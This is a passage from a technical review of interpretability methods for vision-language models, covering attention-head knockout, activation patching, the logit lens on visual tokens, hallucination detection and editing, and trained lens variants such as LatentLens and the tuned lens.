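Even knocking out 400 random heads had a fifth of the effect. Most of the damage sets matter for other tasks, since masking their attention to text lowered the model's score by 0.23 to 0.78 on a question it could answer from text alone. The exception was the set that attends mostly to the first prompt token. The last row shows that the model did not need the 100 heads that attend most to the image at all, so attention maps can mislead readers about which heads matter.

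Kadir and Sonntag also drew 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the discovered set. The random sets averaged an NCS of −0.001, and the discovered set scored 19 standard deviations higher. They needed that many draws because 20 random sets can't give a *p*-value below 1/21, or 0.048, which is too weak when testing 12 sets at once. Only two of the 12 passed the corrected test, both from the question tokens. Matching the random heads for image attention as well as layer didn't remove any of the effects. The four sets found from the last position's attention failed against both kinds of control.

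A separate test on grids of four photographs compared hiding the photograph with the answer from the heads with hiding another of the same size. The eight sets of heads found from question or answer tokens removed 25–53% of the effect of greying out the answer photograph, and the four last-position sets removed at most 1%. This comparison cancels general damage better than the NCS does. It doesn't fully cancel the effect of renormalisation, because heads that attend more to the answer photograph also lose more attention when it is hidden.

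Random controls matter even more when researchers redirect attention instead of removing it. Kadir and Sonntag forced each set of heads to attend to one photograph in a grid and measured how far the model's answer shifted toward that photograph. Scores for single random sets from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 discovered sets clearly beat its random sets. Two earlier papers on visual heads had each used a single random set as their baseline, so almost any result could have looked strong or weak depending on which set was drawn.

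Even the strongest set has a modest absolute effect. With all 100 heads masked, the model still gave the correct answer a probability of 0.883, so the heads contribute to the answer but are not strictly necessary for it.

### How the answer can survive a cut

The simplest reason for seeing no drop after knockout is that the window covers too few layers. Blocking attention in all layers solves that problem, but information could still pass through other positions and heads.

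Kim and colleagues found an example of a missed position. They asked ten VLMs to name the main object in a photograph, using 200 images for each model that it had answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the prompt ends with a role marker, which signals the model's turn, and then a colon in the last position. Blocking the colon's access to the image had the largest effect on the answer's logit (its score before the softmax), but blocking the role marker's access also had a substantial effect. When only the colon and two pieces of the role marker had access to the image, 97.7% of the logit remained. Blocking only the last position therefore still lets image information through at the role marker. Kim and colleagues say this is why Neo and colleagues did not fully stop the flow when they blocked the last position.

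The words of the question received hardly any image information here, unlike in the GQA experiments. The prompts may explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues used a question with no object name and no options. They also ran this test with only the most important heads switched on, which could have hidden weaker routes.

Redundant heads can also hide a drop, because each covers for the loss of another. When Kim and colleagues disabled one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. They then disabled many heads at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

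predicted logit = *b* + θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x* is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is disabled, and θ estimates the head's contribution. On average, the model explained more than 77% of the variance in every VLM. When two heads are interchangeable, the model attributes part of their contribution to each, whereas removing heads one at a time shows no contribution from either.

Kim and colleagues disabled every head, then switched the top-ranked ones back on until the answer's logit reached 80% of its normal value. To bring the logit below 20% in an intact model, they had to disable many more heads than that, and the gap grew with model size. A small group of heads was enough to produce most of the logit, but many others could replace it.

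A model may also keep its answer after a knockout through self-repair, in which later parts of the model change what they do once an earlier part is missing. Researchers have documented this in text-only language models, where the repair is usually partial. A single knockout isn't enough to distinguish self-repair from redundancy, in which spare heads already carry the information in a normal run.

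Zhang's work includes a clear case of compensation in VLMs. The 32 selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B hardly mattered for matching corresponding points on different objects of the same kind. Zhang then trained a small add-on to the attention layers throughout the model, which raised accuracy by 34.8 points. Copying only the 32 heads' new attention patterns into the untrained model recovered 35% of that gain, but restoring the old patterns in the trained model removed only 16% of it. In InternVL3.5-8B the figures were 28% and 3%. Knockout-style removal alone would have made it seem that training had barely involved these heads.

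### Which route the model normally takes

Knockout shows what a model can do without a path, but researchers usually want to know what it does with every path intact. Salazar and colleagues therefore combined knockout with activation patching on three tasks: naming an object, locating it relative to another object, and locating it within the picture. They used 400 synthetic images of coloured shapes for each task, as well as photographs.

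Salazar and colleagues' main test uses one question and two images, say of a cat and a dog. They run the model on the cat image but replace the states at the question words, in every layer, with those from a run on the dog image. If the answer becomes "dog", the model is taking the object's identity from the question words. If it stays "cat", the information comes from somewhere else. They keep only pairs in which the model answers correctly for both images.

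They also patched one layer at a time and measured the result with a restoration score:

(*P*(dog) after the patch − *P*(dog) in the cat run) / (*P*(dog) in the dog run − *P*(dog) in the cat run)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means the model favours "dog" as strongly as if it had received the dog picture.

Another test checks whether the question words are sufficient. The researcher replaces the picture with random noise and inserts the question-word states from a run on the real picture. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B alongside those of three all-layer knockouts.

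| Task and images | Answer follows the patched question words | Change in accuracy: image cut from last position | Change: image cut from question words | Change: question words cut from last position | Accuracy with a noise image and patched question words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object, synthetic | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Object, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 81.9% |
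| Relation, synthetic | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Relation, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 94.9% |
| Location, synthetic | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Location, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 95.8% |

The problem is clearest in object naming. Patching the question words almost never changed the answer, so Salazar and colleagues conclude that the last position reads the object directly from the image. Yet cutting that direct path did not hurt performance. From the knockout result alone, a researcher would have concluded that the path was unused. The noise test explains why performance held up. The question words hold enough information to name the object, but the model follows the image tokens when the two conflict.

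For spatial relations, the model relied on the question words. Patching the image tokens changed the answer in early layers but no longer did so by the middle of the network, where the answer depended on the question words instead. For location, the route depended on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model must first find the right object in a cluttered photograph, which a picture of a single shape doesn't require. The pattern was much the same in Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, and rewording the question didn't change the route.

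Some of the zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Accuracy on the synthetic images was 100%, and Salazar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it ranked first among the allowed options. A cut could make the right answer much less probable without changing that ranking. In 399 of 400 cases in the noise test for synthetic location, the model's top-ranked word was "center", which isn't one of the four allowed answers. The right answer still ranked highest among those four every time, so accuracy was 100% even though the restoration score was only 0.08.

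Salazar and colleagues left role markers and other template tokens out of both the patches and the cuts. Image information could therefore have passed through those tokens, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and still counted as "direct". Salazar and colleagues raise this possibility for the cut between the question words and the last position.

The patching test is also limited, because it puts the image and the question words in conflict and shows only which one determines the answer when they disagree. In a normal run the two agree, and the other source may still contribute. Patching comes closer than knockout to showing what a model normally uses, but it is also an intervention.

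The opposite error is possible with LLaVA-1.5-7B, where cutting a path that apparently doesn't carry the answer caused a large drop. According to Salazar and colleagues, this model also names objects through the direct route. But when they blocked attention from the question words to the image, its accuracy on synthetic shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image, even though the last position could still attend to the image. Perhaps the model uses the direct route only if the question words carry information that an image is present. This would also fit Kaduri and colleagues' experiment, in which the model apologised instead of describing the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B lost no accuracy from the same cut, so the effect doesn't occur in all VLMs.

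### Layers without attention edges

All of these tests assume that the connection between two positions can be cut separately. In a softmax attention layer, each pair of positions has its own weight, so a researcher can stop the question words from reading the image while the last position still reads it. A recurrent layer processes tokens in order, and each token updates a fixed-size memory that later tokens read from. By the time the model reaches the question, the memory mixes the image with everything else, and no separate weight connects a question word to an image patch. A researcher could skip the updates at the image positions, but that would remove the image for every later position in the layer.

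In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left Qwen3.5-9B out of their knockout experiment because three of every four blocks use a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet. Only eight of the model's 32 layers have attention edges to mask, and image information can travel through the other 24. If the answer stayed the same after a cut in those eight layers, we would learn little about whether the model needs the image. Patching replaces the hidden states themselves, so it doesn't depend on edges, and the researchers could use it on all seven of their models, including Qwen3.5-9B.

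## The logit lens: reading visual tokens as words

The logit lens reads hidden states from an unmodified run of the model, whereas knockout and patching change the run. The lens needs no attention edges, so it also works on the recurrent layers where knockout fails.

### The formula

For the hidden state *h*ᵢ(*l*) at position *i* after layer *l*, the lens computes

*P*ᵢ(*l*) = softmax( *W* · norm(*h*ᵢ(*l*)) )

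where norm is the final normalisation and *W* the unembedding. This is the model's own next-word calculation, applied at any layer and position.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula in a way that makes its assumption clear. Every later layer adds an update *u* to the state, so the model's real output is

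softmax( *W* · norm(*h*(*l*) + *u*(*l*+1) + … + *u*(32)) )

The logit lens sets the updates from all later layers to zero. A reading at layer 20 for the last token position therefore shows what the model would predict if its last 12 layers added nothing.

For brevity, Zhang and colleagues leave the normalisation out of all their equations, including this formula. Code that leaves it out will give different probabilities, because the length of the vector affects how sharply the softmax favours the top word. This matters for any method that compares a lens probability with a fixed threshold.

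### The answer at the last position

The lens should work at the last position because training directly pushes the state there towards the next word. A word already predicted by a middle layer can then remain in the running sum until the end. In GPT-2, an early text-only model, the decoded predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

The lens works less well on other models. In the text model GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that it systematically gives some words a higher probability than the model's real output does, until the very end of the network. To reduce this bias, they designed the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer.

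Zhang and colleagues used the plain lens to track the answers to their GQA questions through the 40 layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B. The vocabulary has separate entries for "wood" and "Wood", so they tracked both forms. The probability of the lowercase answer is near zero in the lower layers, rises sharply around the middle of the model to between about 20% and 70% depending on the question type, and then falls almost to zero. The probability of the capitalised form stays low until after layer 20, when that form replaces the lowercase one. The model apparently determines the content of the answer first and its capitalisation later.

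The lowercase answer, "wood", appears in the same middle layers where the last position depended on the question in the knockout experiments. Someone who tracked only the capitalized "Wood" would conclude that the answer appears much later than it does.

When the question names the options, copying could partly explain the rise of the lowercase answer. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same rise occurs for questions that don't contain the answer, such as one asking which part of the image the dog is in.

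### Words at visual tokens

The argument from training doesn't extend to visual tokens, which have no next-word target. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) shows that the gradient, which training uses to adjust each state, is exactly zero for a visual token's state after the final layer. No layer remains in which another position could attend to that state, so changing it can't affect the answer.

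Visual-token states in earlier layers receive a gradient only through the text positions that attend to them, and it shrinks when those positions give them little attention. This gradient trains the states to be useful to the text positions, whether or not they decode to words. A reading of a visual token at layer 25 describes a state that the model can still use, while a reading after layer 32 describes a vector that has no further effect on the answer.

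Neo and colleagues suggest a reason the lens works on visual tokens anyway. In one account of text-only models, the layers build a prediction by strengthening the directions of suitable words in the hidden state. The same layers may do this to any hidden state, including one from an image.

To measure how often it works, they took 170 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Each contained an object about half as wide and a third as high as the image. At every visual token on the object, they checked whether the top-ranked word piece matched the object's class name. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the tokens matched. The best layer was, on average, number 25.7 of 33, a count that seems to include the input to the first layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, tested on 253 images, 6.5% of the tokens matched, and the best layer was on average number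 25.1 of 29.

Choosing the best layer separately for each image makes these figures higher than any single layer would give. Neo and colleagues also don't report how often the class name comes top outside the object. But the test accepts only the class name, so a token on a cat that decoded to "fur" would count as a failure. The 23.7% therefore doesn't mean that the other three quarters of the tokens were unreadable.

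Many of the readings were more specific than a class name. On a patterned sweater, the lens gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", and the researchers took "diam" as the start of "diamond", describing the pattern. On a child's face it gave "look" and "gaz", presumably from "gaze". In a picture of a switch, words for "year" and "month" appeared in Chinese and Korean. These are selected examples from a range of middle and late layers, and completing a fragment takes some guesswork ("diam" could also begin "diameter").

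A word decoded at a patch also may not describe that patch. In the apple picture, number words still appeared in the background after researchers replaced the tokens there. Neo and colleagues suggest that the numbers may be an artefact of the language model's processing. One possible explanation is attention among the visual tokens, through which a background patch low in the picture could pick up information about apples higher up, even after a researcher has erased the patch's own content.

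### Finding objects that are not in the picture

VLMs often mention objects that the image doesn't contain, which researchers call hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the lens to detect such objects and then tried to remove them from the caption. They define the model's "internal confidence" in an object *o* as

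*c*(*o*) = the highest value of *P*ᵢ(*l*)[*o*] over all visual tokens *i* and all layers *l*

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, that is the maximum over 576 × 32 = 18,432 readings. If the object's name is split into several word pieces, the highest-scoring piece is used, which can inflate the score when that piece also occurs in other words.

One example is a photograph of a man and a girl on a horse. LLaVA's caption also mentions a bench and a dining table. The internal confidence is 96% for "horse", 30% for "girl" and 2% for "dining table".

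To test the score, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B caption 5,000 COCO images and checked the objects in each caption against the labels. The baseline was the probability the model gave the object's name when writing the caption. The table shows the ROC AUC, the chance that a real object scores higher than a hallucinated one (random guessing gives 0.5). The last two rows come from a smaller test on 500 images.

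| Model | Output probability | Internal confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The lens does better than the output probability in all four models, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B it would still rank about a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

InstructBLIP's visual tokens are readable even though its developers trained only the connector and left the language model unchanged. Readable visual tokens therefore don't require a language model tuned on images.

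The removal method, ProjectAway, edits the hidden state *k* of every visual token at one layer. It uses a vector *t*, the hidden state that the language model produces for the object's name as text. Wherever *k* · *t* is positive, it replaces *k* with

*k* − α · (*k* · *t* / ‖*t*‖²) · *t*

At α = 1, the edit removes the part of *k* that points along *t*. For LLaVA, Jiang and colleagues chose α = 3.5, which reverses that part and makes it 2.5 times as large as before, pushing the state away from the object.

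They first applied it to objects they already knew to be hallucinated, using captions of 5,000 images. Editing one object at a time removed 86% of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions, but only 7% of real ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects leave a weaker trace in the image states. Making the edit as late as layer 19 may also help keep real objects in the captions. In Kaduri and colleagues' knockout experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B transferred the information needed for a description in layers 4 to 20, so most of that transfer had probably happened before the edit.

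Editing reduces hallucination overall by much less than 86%. Editing out all of an image's hallucinated objects together removed 73% of them from LLaVA's captions, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell by only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348. If the 73% applies to the same total, the new captions contained roughly 2,000 hallucinated objects that the old ones did not. Editing out the real objects instead raised the total slightly, to 4,583, so the reduction was not just the result of changing the captions at random. Editing out hallucinated objects hardly changed the number of correctly mentioned objects.

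In practice, nobody knows in advance which objects are hallucinated, so the full method edits out every mentioned object whose internal confidence is below a threshold (0.1 for LLaVA and 0.2 for InstructBLIP). The next table shows the number of hallucinated objects in captions of 500 other images. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, beam search compares several candidate captions, and OPERA is an earlier method that penalises attention patterns linked to hallucination.

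| Model | Beam search | Greedy decoding | OPERA | Lens and ProjectAway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 564 | 512 | 472 | 419 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 583 | 532 | 462 | 444 |

Jiang and colleagues report reductions of 25.7% and 23.8% relative to beam search; relative to OPERA, the reductions are 11% and 4%. The headings of the two hallucination rates in their table appear to be swapped, so the counts are safer to use. The method also reduced hallucination in LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1 with no loss of real objects, but it needed thresholds of 0.4 and 0.3, so the same internal confidence evidently doesn't mean the same thing in different models.

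These edits are only indirect evidence about the lens, because the direction *t* comes from the hidden state of a word in the prompt, whereas the lens uses the unembedding. Their success shows that image and text states share directions that affect the caption, but not that the model uses the particular direction the lens decodes.

### Where the object is, and what to call it

A researcher can also draw a map by keeping one value for each patch instead of taking the maximum over the whole image. Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B name the main object in an ImageNet photograph, then marked the patches where the lens probability of that name was above a threshold. The resulting outlines classified 76.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.3% for a map of the VLM's attention. But TextSpan, a method that uses only the CLIP image encoder, reached 75.6%. Most of the location information that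 the lens makes easy to read is therefore available before the language model begins.

How well the maps work depends heavily on the word. Jiang and colleagues checked how often a patch's correct COCO class was among the top three lens predictions. This was true for 92.0% of toilet patches, 57.7% of cat patches and only 0.5% of person patches. They suggest that patches showing people decode to more specific words, such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl". People account for about a fifth of the patches tested, and including them lowers the overall figure from about 41% to 32.7%.

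A low score for "person" is therefore poor evidence that a picture contains no people. Similarly, the hallucination detector could flag a real object as hallucinated because the caption uses a less typical name for it.

### Training a model to produce better maps

Lens maps are often sparse and confusing in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki therefore fine-tuned models to produce better ones. Their Logit Lens Loss needs a box around an object and a word *v* for it. With *P*(*v*) as the lens probability of that word at a visual token after the final layer, the loss is

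*L* = − (mean of log *P*(*v*) over tokens inside the box) − (mean of log(1 − *P*(*v*)) over tokens outside it)

The first term rewards the word inside the box and the second penalises it elsewhere. For a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", they apply the loss to "woman", "blue" and "shirt" separately and average the results. They add half of *L* to the ordinary next-word loss.

They trained the connector and a small add-on to the language model's layers, and left the unembedding unchanged. Most of the training used RefCOCO and its two sister datasets, in which each phrase refers to one object in a COCO photograph, mixed with ordinary instruction data without boxes. For the yes/no test, they trained separate models on about 160,000 questions of the form "Is there a cat in the image?"

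| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | Next-word loss only | With Logit Lens Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap of map and object, RefCOCO (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Correct box written as text, RefCOCO (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.9 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1 | 90.6 | 91.5 |
| Yes/no questions about objects, POPE (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
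| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| Median error when pointing at an object (pixels) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.6 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| General questions, GQA (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4 | 60.5 | 60.7 |

The maps clearly improve. The ratio of the average lens probability inside the box to the average over the whole image also roughly triples, while ordinary fine-tuning doesn't raise it. In a picture full of people, the map still doesn't outline them well.

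Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute the original poor maps to attention, which they think mixes text into the visual tokens until the tokens lose their link to the image. That can't be the cause here, because their prompts place the image first, so the causal mask keeps the question from affecting the visual tokens. A better explanation, based on their own gradient result, is that ordinary training never rewards a visual token for decoding to the right word.

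They also describe the new maps as more "faithful". A faithful explanation reflects what the model used to reach its answer, but comparing a map with a human-drawn box tests only whether the map is correct. The loss acts on the final-layer states of visual tokens, and even after fine-tuning, no later layer lets other positions attend to those states. The map is in effect a second output that is trained to locate objects and shares earlier layers with the answer.

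Those shared layers could explain why some answers improve too. Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned only on the RefCOCO mixture scored 87.9% on POPE with the extra loss and 86.3% without it. But the extra loss also trains the visual tokens directly on where objects are, so the gain may come from that supervision rather than from readable states. When the models had to write down an object's bounding box on RefCOCO, the extra loss raised accuracy by less than one point over ordinary fine-tuning, although it raised overlap on the maps by more than six.

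## When the words the lens gives are wrong or missing

A visual token can hold clear information about its patch and still give a useless logit lens reading. This happens in four ways, each with its own remedy.

The logit lens often can't decode early layers, because the unembedding is suited to states near the end of the network. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (*LATENTLENS*, 2026) built nine VLMs and found that the logit lens gave a fitting word for fewer than 25% of visual tokens in the lower layers. In the three VLMs built on OLMo-7B, an open language model, the share rose to 60–80% at layers 24 and 30. In three of the other six, it stayed low throughout.

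The lens can also return a piece of a word instead of a word that names a concept. OLMo's vocabulary has no single entry for "belfry", which it splits into "b", "elf" and "ry", so the lens can't return "belfry" for a patch showing a bell tower.

Sometimes the lens gives a likely next word instead of what the patch shows. For one image patch containing the written word "couch", the lens returned "potato". The unembedding predicts what comes next, and "couch potato" is a common phrase. Someone who took the output as a description would wrongly conclude that the image showed a potato.

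Frequent words such as "a" and "in" can outrank the word that describes the patch, even when the state points in that word's direction.

### Why "the" can beat "dog"

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and a visual token on a dog had the state (2, 1). Let the unembedding vector for "dog" be (0.9, 0.4) and the one for "the" be (0.5, 2). The logit lens scores each word by the inner product:

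"dog": 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2

"the": 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.0

So "the" scores highest, even though the state points almost exactly along "dog". This happens because the vector for "the" is about twice as long, and the inner product grows with vector length. Rescaling the state, as normalisation does, doesn't change the order because it multiplies both scores by the same factor.

Cosine similarity divides each inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it shows which word's direction is closest to that of the state. It gives 1.00 for "dog" and 0.65 for "the", which reverses the order. But the model uses the inner product to choose its next word, so at the last position "the" would correctly describe what the model is about to write.

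Another remedy is to remove whatever the states have in common. If the average state over many images were (1, 1), subtracting it would leave (1, 0), and "dog" would then have the larger inner product, 0.9 to 0.5. Removing the component along (0, 1) instead would leave (2, 0), and "dog" would again have the larger inner product, 1.8 to 1.0.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, remove directions in this way. They take token embeddings of captions from the training data and compute their principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. With *m* as the average caption embedding and *k*₁, *k*₂, … as the top components, they replace each visual embedding *v* with

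*v* − Σ ((*v* − *m*) · *k*ᵢ) *k*ᵢ

They then applied the logit lens to 11 patches from four images, at layers 26 to 28. Before the change, the top entries were mostly punctuation, short words such as "a", "by" and "and", or a formatting marker. Afterwards, 10 of the 11 patches gave a content word, including "bench", "doorway", "deck" and "refrigerator".

Eleven example patches can show that this failure occurs, but not how often. Saini and colleagues give no count over a larger set and no comparison with removing random directions. They attribute the failure to training, which they say pushes visual embeddings so far towards text that language patterns overwrite visual detail. The readings could also arise because function words are very common in text, so a next-word readout near the output tends to favour them whether or not the model uses that part of the state.

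They also trained linear classifiers to detect 80 kinds of COCO object from the visual tokens, and the classifiers did better at every layer after the top components were removed. Projecting a direction out of a state can't add information to it, so if the classifiers read the projected states directly, the gain means that information about the objects was already there and became easier to extract.

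The effect on behaviour is better documented. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the components lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 52.8% to 45.6%, while recall of real objects fell from 77.9% to 75.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of such captions fell from 35.2% to 29.8% with no loss of recall. These results support using the edit to reduce hallucination, but they don't show whether the words in the lens readings were the cause.

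### Comparing image states with words in context

Krojer and colleagues replace the vocabulary with a large collection of text states. Their method, LatentLens, works as follows.

1. Run 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a dataset of described image regions, through the VLM's language model.
2. Store the hidden state at each word piece in eight of the layers, keeping at most 20 examples per vocabulary entry and layer.
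3. Take the hidden state of a visual token and compute its cosine similarity with every stored state.
4. Return the closest matches, each with the caption it came from.

A patch on a clock tower, for example, matches the state at "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". Because the method has the whole caption, it can return the full word "belfry" when the match is on only one piece of it. It compares the visual token with the state at a word rather than with a prediction of the next word, and it returns "couch" where the logit lens gave "potato". The matching state can also come from a different layer than the visual token.

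Visual tokens entering the language model resemble text states from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, more than those from its first layers. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. A visual token arrives with context already supplied by the image encoder, while a text token gathers its context over several layers. In their own VLMs, visual tokens then change little, often keeping a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their initial state through the middle layers. Comparing an early visual token with the input or output vocabulary therefore matches it to the wrong stage of text processing.

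They combined three language models with three image encoders to make nine VLMs, and trained only the connector, so the language models had never adjusted to images. They also included six existing VLMs, from LLaVA-1.5-7B to Molmo-72B, and sampled 100 patches per model at each layer tested.

GPT-5 judged each visual token using the image, with a red box around the token and its eight neighbours, and the top five words from one method. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words named something visible in the box, described a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the picture. To check these judgements, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with them 84.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

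Averaged over all 15 VLMs and all layers, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for what Krojer and colleagues call EmbeddingLens, which uses cosine similarity with the input embeddings. The results varied widely between models. LatentLens scored 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 55–62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33–35% on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. On Molmo-72B, the simpler EmbeddingLens reached 70%, close to the 78% for LatentLens.

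### What the 68% measures

The judge's standard is generous because, with five words and three ways to match, generic words can pass. Among the matches for ten of the models, the most frequent words in the "related idea" group were "foreground" and "background", which fit almost any photograph. Concrete matches made up 65% of the total, and the most common words among them were "black", "white" and "gray".

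The study therefore needs a baseline for how often the judge would accept words unrelated to the patch, but it doesn't report one. Two of its other experiments give a rough idea. After 100 training steps, when a connector had learned hardly anything, LatentLens scored about 12%. The researchers also trained a connector to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The score fell from 72.3% to about 38%, and the accepted words were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

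Neither figure is a true chance level. The barely trained connector may produce states unlike any in a finished VLM, and the model trained on positions may well have learned to encode "upper". But the 38% suggests that a fair part of a score like 68% can come from words that carry little information about the image. A simple, direct check would be to give the judge the words from one patch with the box from an unrelated image and measure how often it answers yes.

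The comparison also depends on each method's word list. LatentLens can only return words from descriptions of scenes, while the logit lens chooses from the whole vocabulary, including fragments of computer code such as "onUpdate". This advantage for LatentLens may explain some of the gap between 68% and 24%. It is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the early connector had the same captions to draw on and still scored 12%. Limiting the logit lens to words that occur in the captions would show how much the word lists matter.

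Even when the lens gives a sensible word, the model may not use that information. VLMs with the image encoder DINOv2, which learned from images without any text, had about as many interpretable tokens as the other VLMs but wrote much worse captions, scoring about 4.4 out of 10 instead of 6.8. Krojer and colleagues say they don't know whether the matched words influence the output. They tried zeroing 30% of the interpretable or uninterpretable tokens to compare the effects on captions, but left out the results because some of the language models behaved too strangely.

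Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, rely more on what the model itself can do with a hidden state. They asked VLMs to transcribe a word printed on a photograph and looked for the attention heads whose output most favoured that word. When they replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with an average, the models could no longer transcribe. The same heads also produced words for ordinary objects. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers".

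Each head multiplies the states it attends to by a fixed matrix. Feucht and colleagues add up these matrices for the selected heads to get one matrix *L*, and read a state as

softmax( *W* · norm(*L* · *h*) )

This gives fitting words from layer 0, before the language model has processed the image. Its judge score was 40.5 points higher than LatentLens's on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and about the same on the other models. So a blank early reading usually reflects the choice of lens, and a different linear map can turn the same state into words.

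Feucht and colleagues also ran a control with random heads. When they tested how well the readings locate an object, average precision on Qwen3-VL-8B was 0.407 with the selected heads, 0.374 with the plain logit lens and 0.302 with random heads. On Qwen3-VL-2B the selected heads scored 0.463 and the logit lens 0.462, so the improvement in location is small at best. The selected heads sit mostly in late layers, and in a normal run no late head attends to a layer-0 state. Feucht and colleagues therefore also edited states within the subspace these heads read, and got Qwen3-VL-2B to describe an ant as an iPod. Unlike a judge's approval, a successful edit is evidence that the model uses the information in that subspace.

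### Training a correction for each layer

For each layer, the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns a matrix *A* and a vector *b*, and decodes *h* + *Ah* + *b* instead of the hidden state *h*. Training minimises the difference, measured by KL divergence, between the decoded token probabilities and those the model outputs after its last layer.

Krojer and colleagues trained such lenses for four VLMs, the three with the lowest logit lens scores and the one with the highest, using about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images.

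| Language model and encoder | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 72.3% | 34.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 74.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 77.4% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 62.3% | 7.1% | 8.9% |

The tuned lens gained 1.8 points on one VLM and did worse on the other three, probably because it is trained to imitate the model's final output. The language model in these VLMs had never trained on images, so its final output at a visual position is whatever a text model predicts after an unfamiliar vector. In the three VLMs with low scores, the logit lens found few fitting words even in the late layers, so a perfect imitation of the final output would still give poor words.

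This doesn't fully explain the OLMo result, where the tuned lens helped in early layers but lost 31–44 points at layers 24 to 31. A lens that close to the output should need almost no correction, so the fitting probably went wrong as well.

*VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) nevertheless uses a trained lens to help a VLM find small objects in large images. The system takes the nouns from the question, decodes the visual tokens, and marks the positions where a decoded word matches a noun. It groups neighbouring matches, crops the image around them, and gives the model the crops and the original image. On V*Bench, a test with questions about such objects, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 64.9% to 74.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 71.7% to 81.7% for InternVL3-8B. Using SAM 3, a separate object-finding model, to choose the crops gave 74.3%, 71.2% and 77.0% respectively.

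The two studies train their lenses similarly. Both use only visual positions and minimise the same divergence from the model's own final-layer distribution. But He and colleagues used finished VLMs, whose language models have usually been trained on images, so the final layer gives a better target. For 58.2% of small COCO objects, decoding that layer directly produced the right word or a synonym at one or more positions on the object. He and colleagues also used a small MLP as their correction, which can learn relations that a single matrix can't.

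The scoring also differs. He and colleagues already know which words to look for, so they count a match anywhere among a position's top entries, even if the other entries are nonsense. Krojer and colleagues ask whether the top five words make sense to a judge who hasn't been told what to expect. A lens could therefore do well on the first task and badly on the second.

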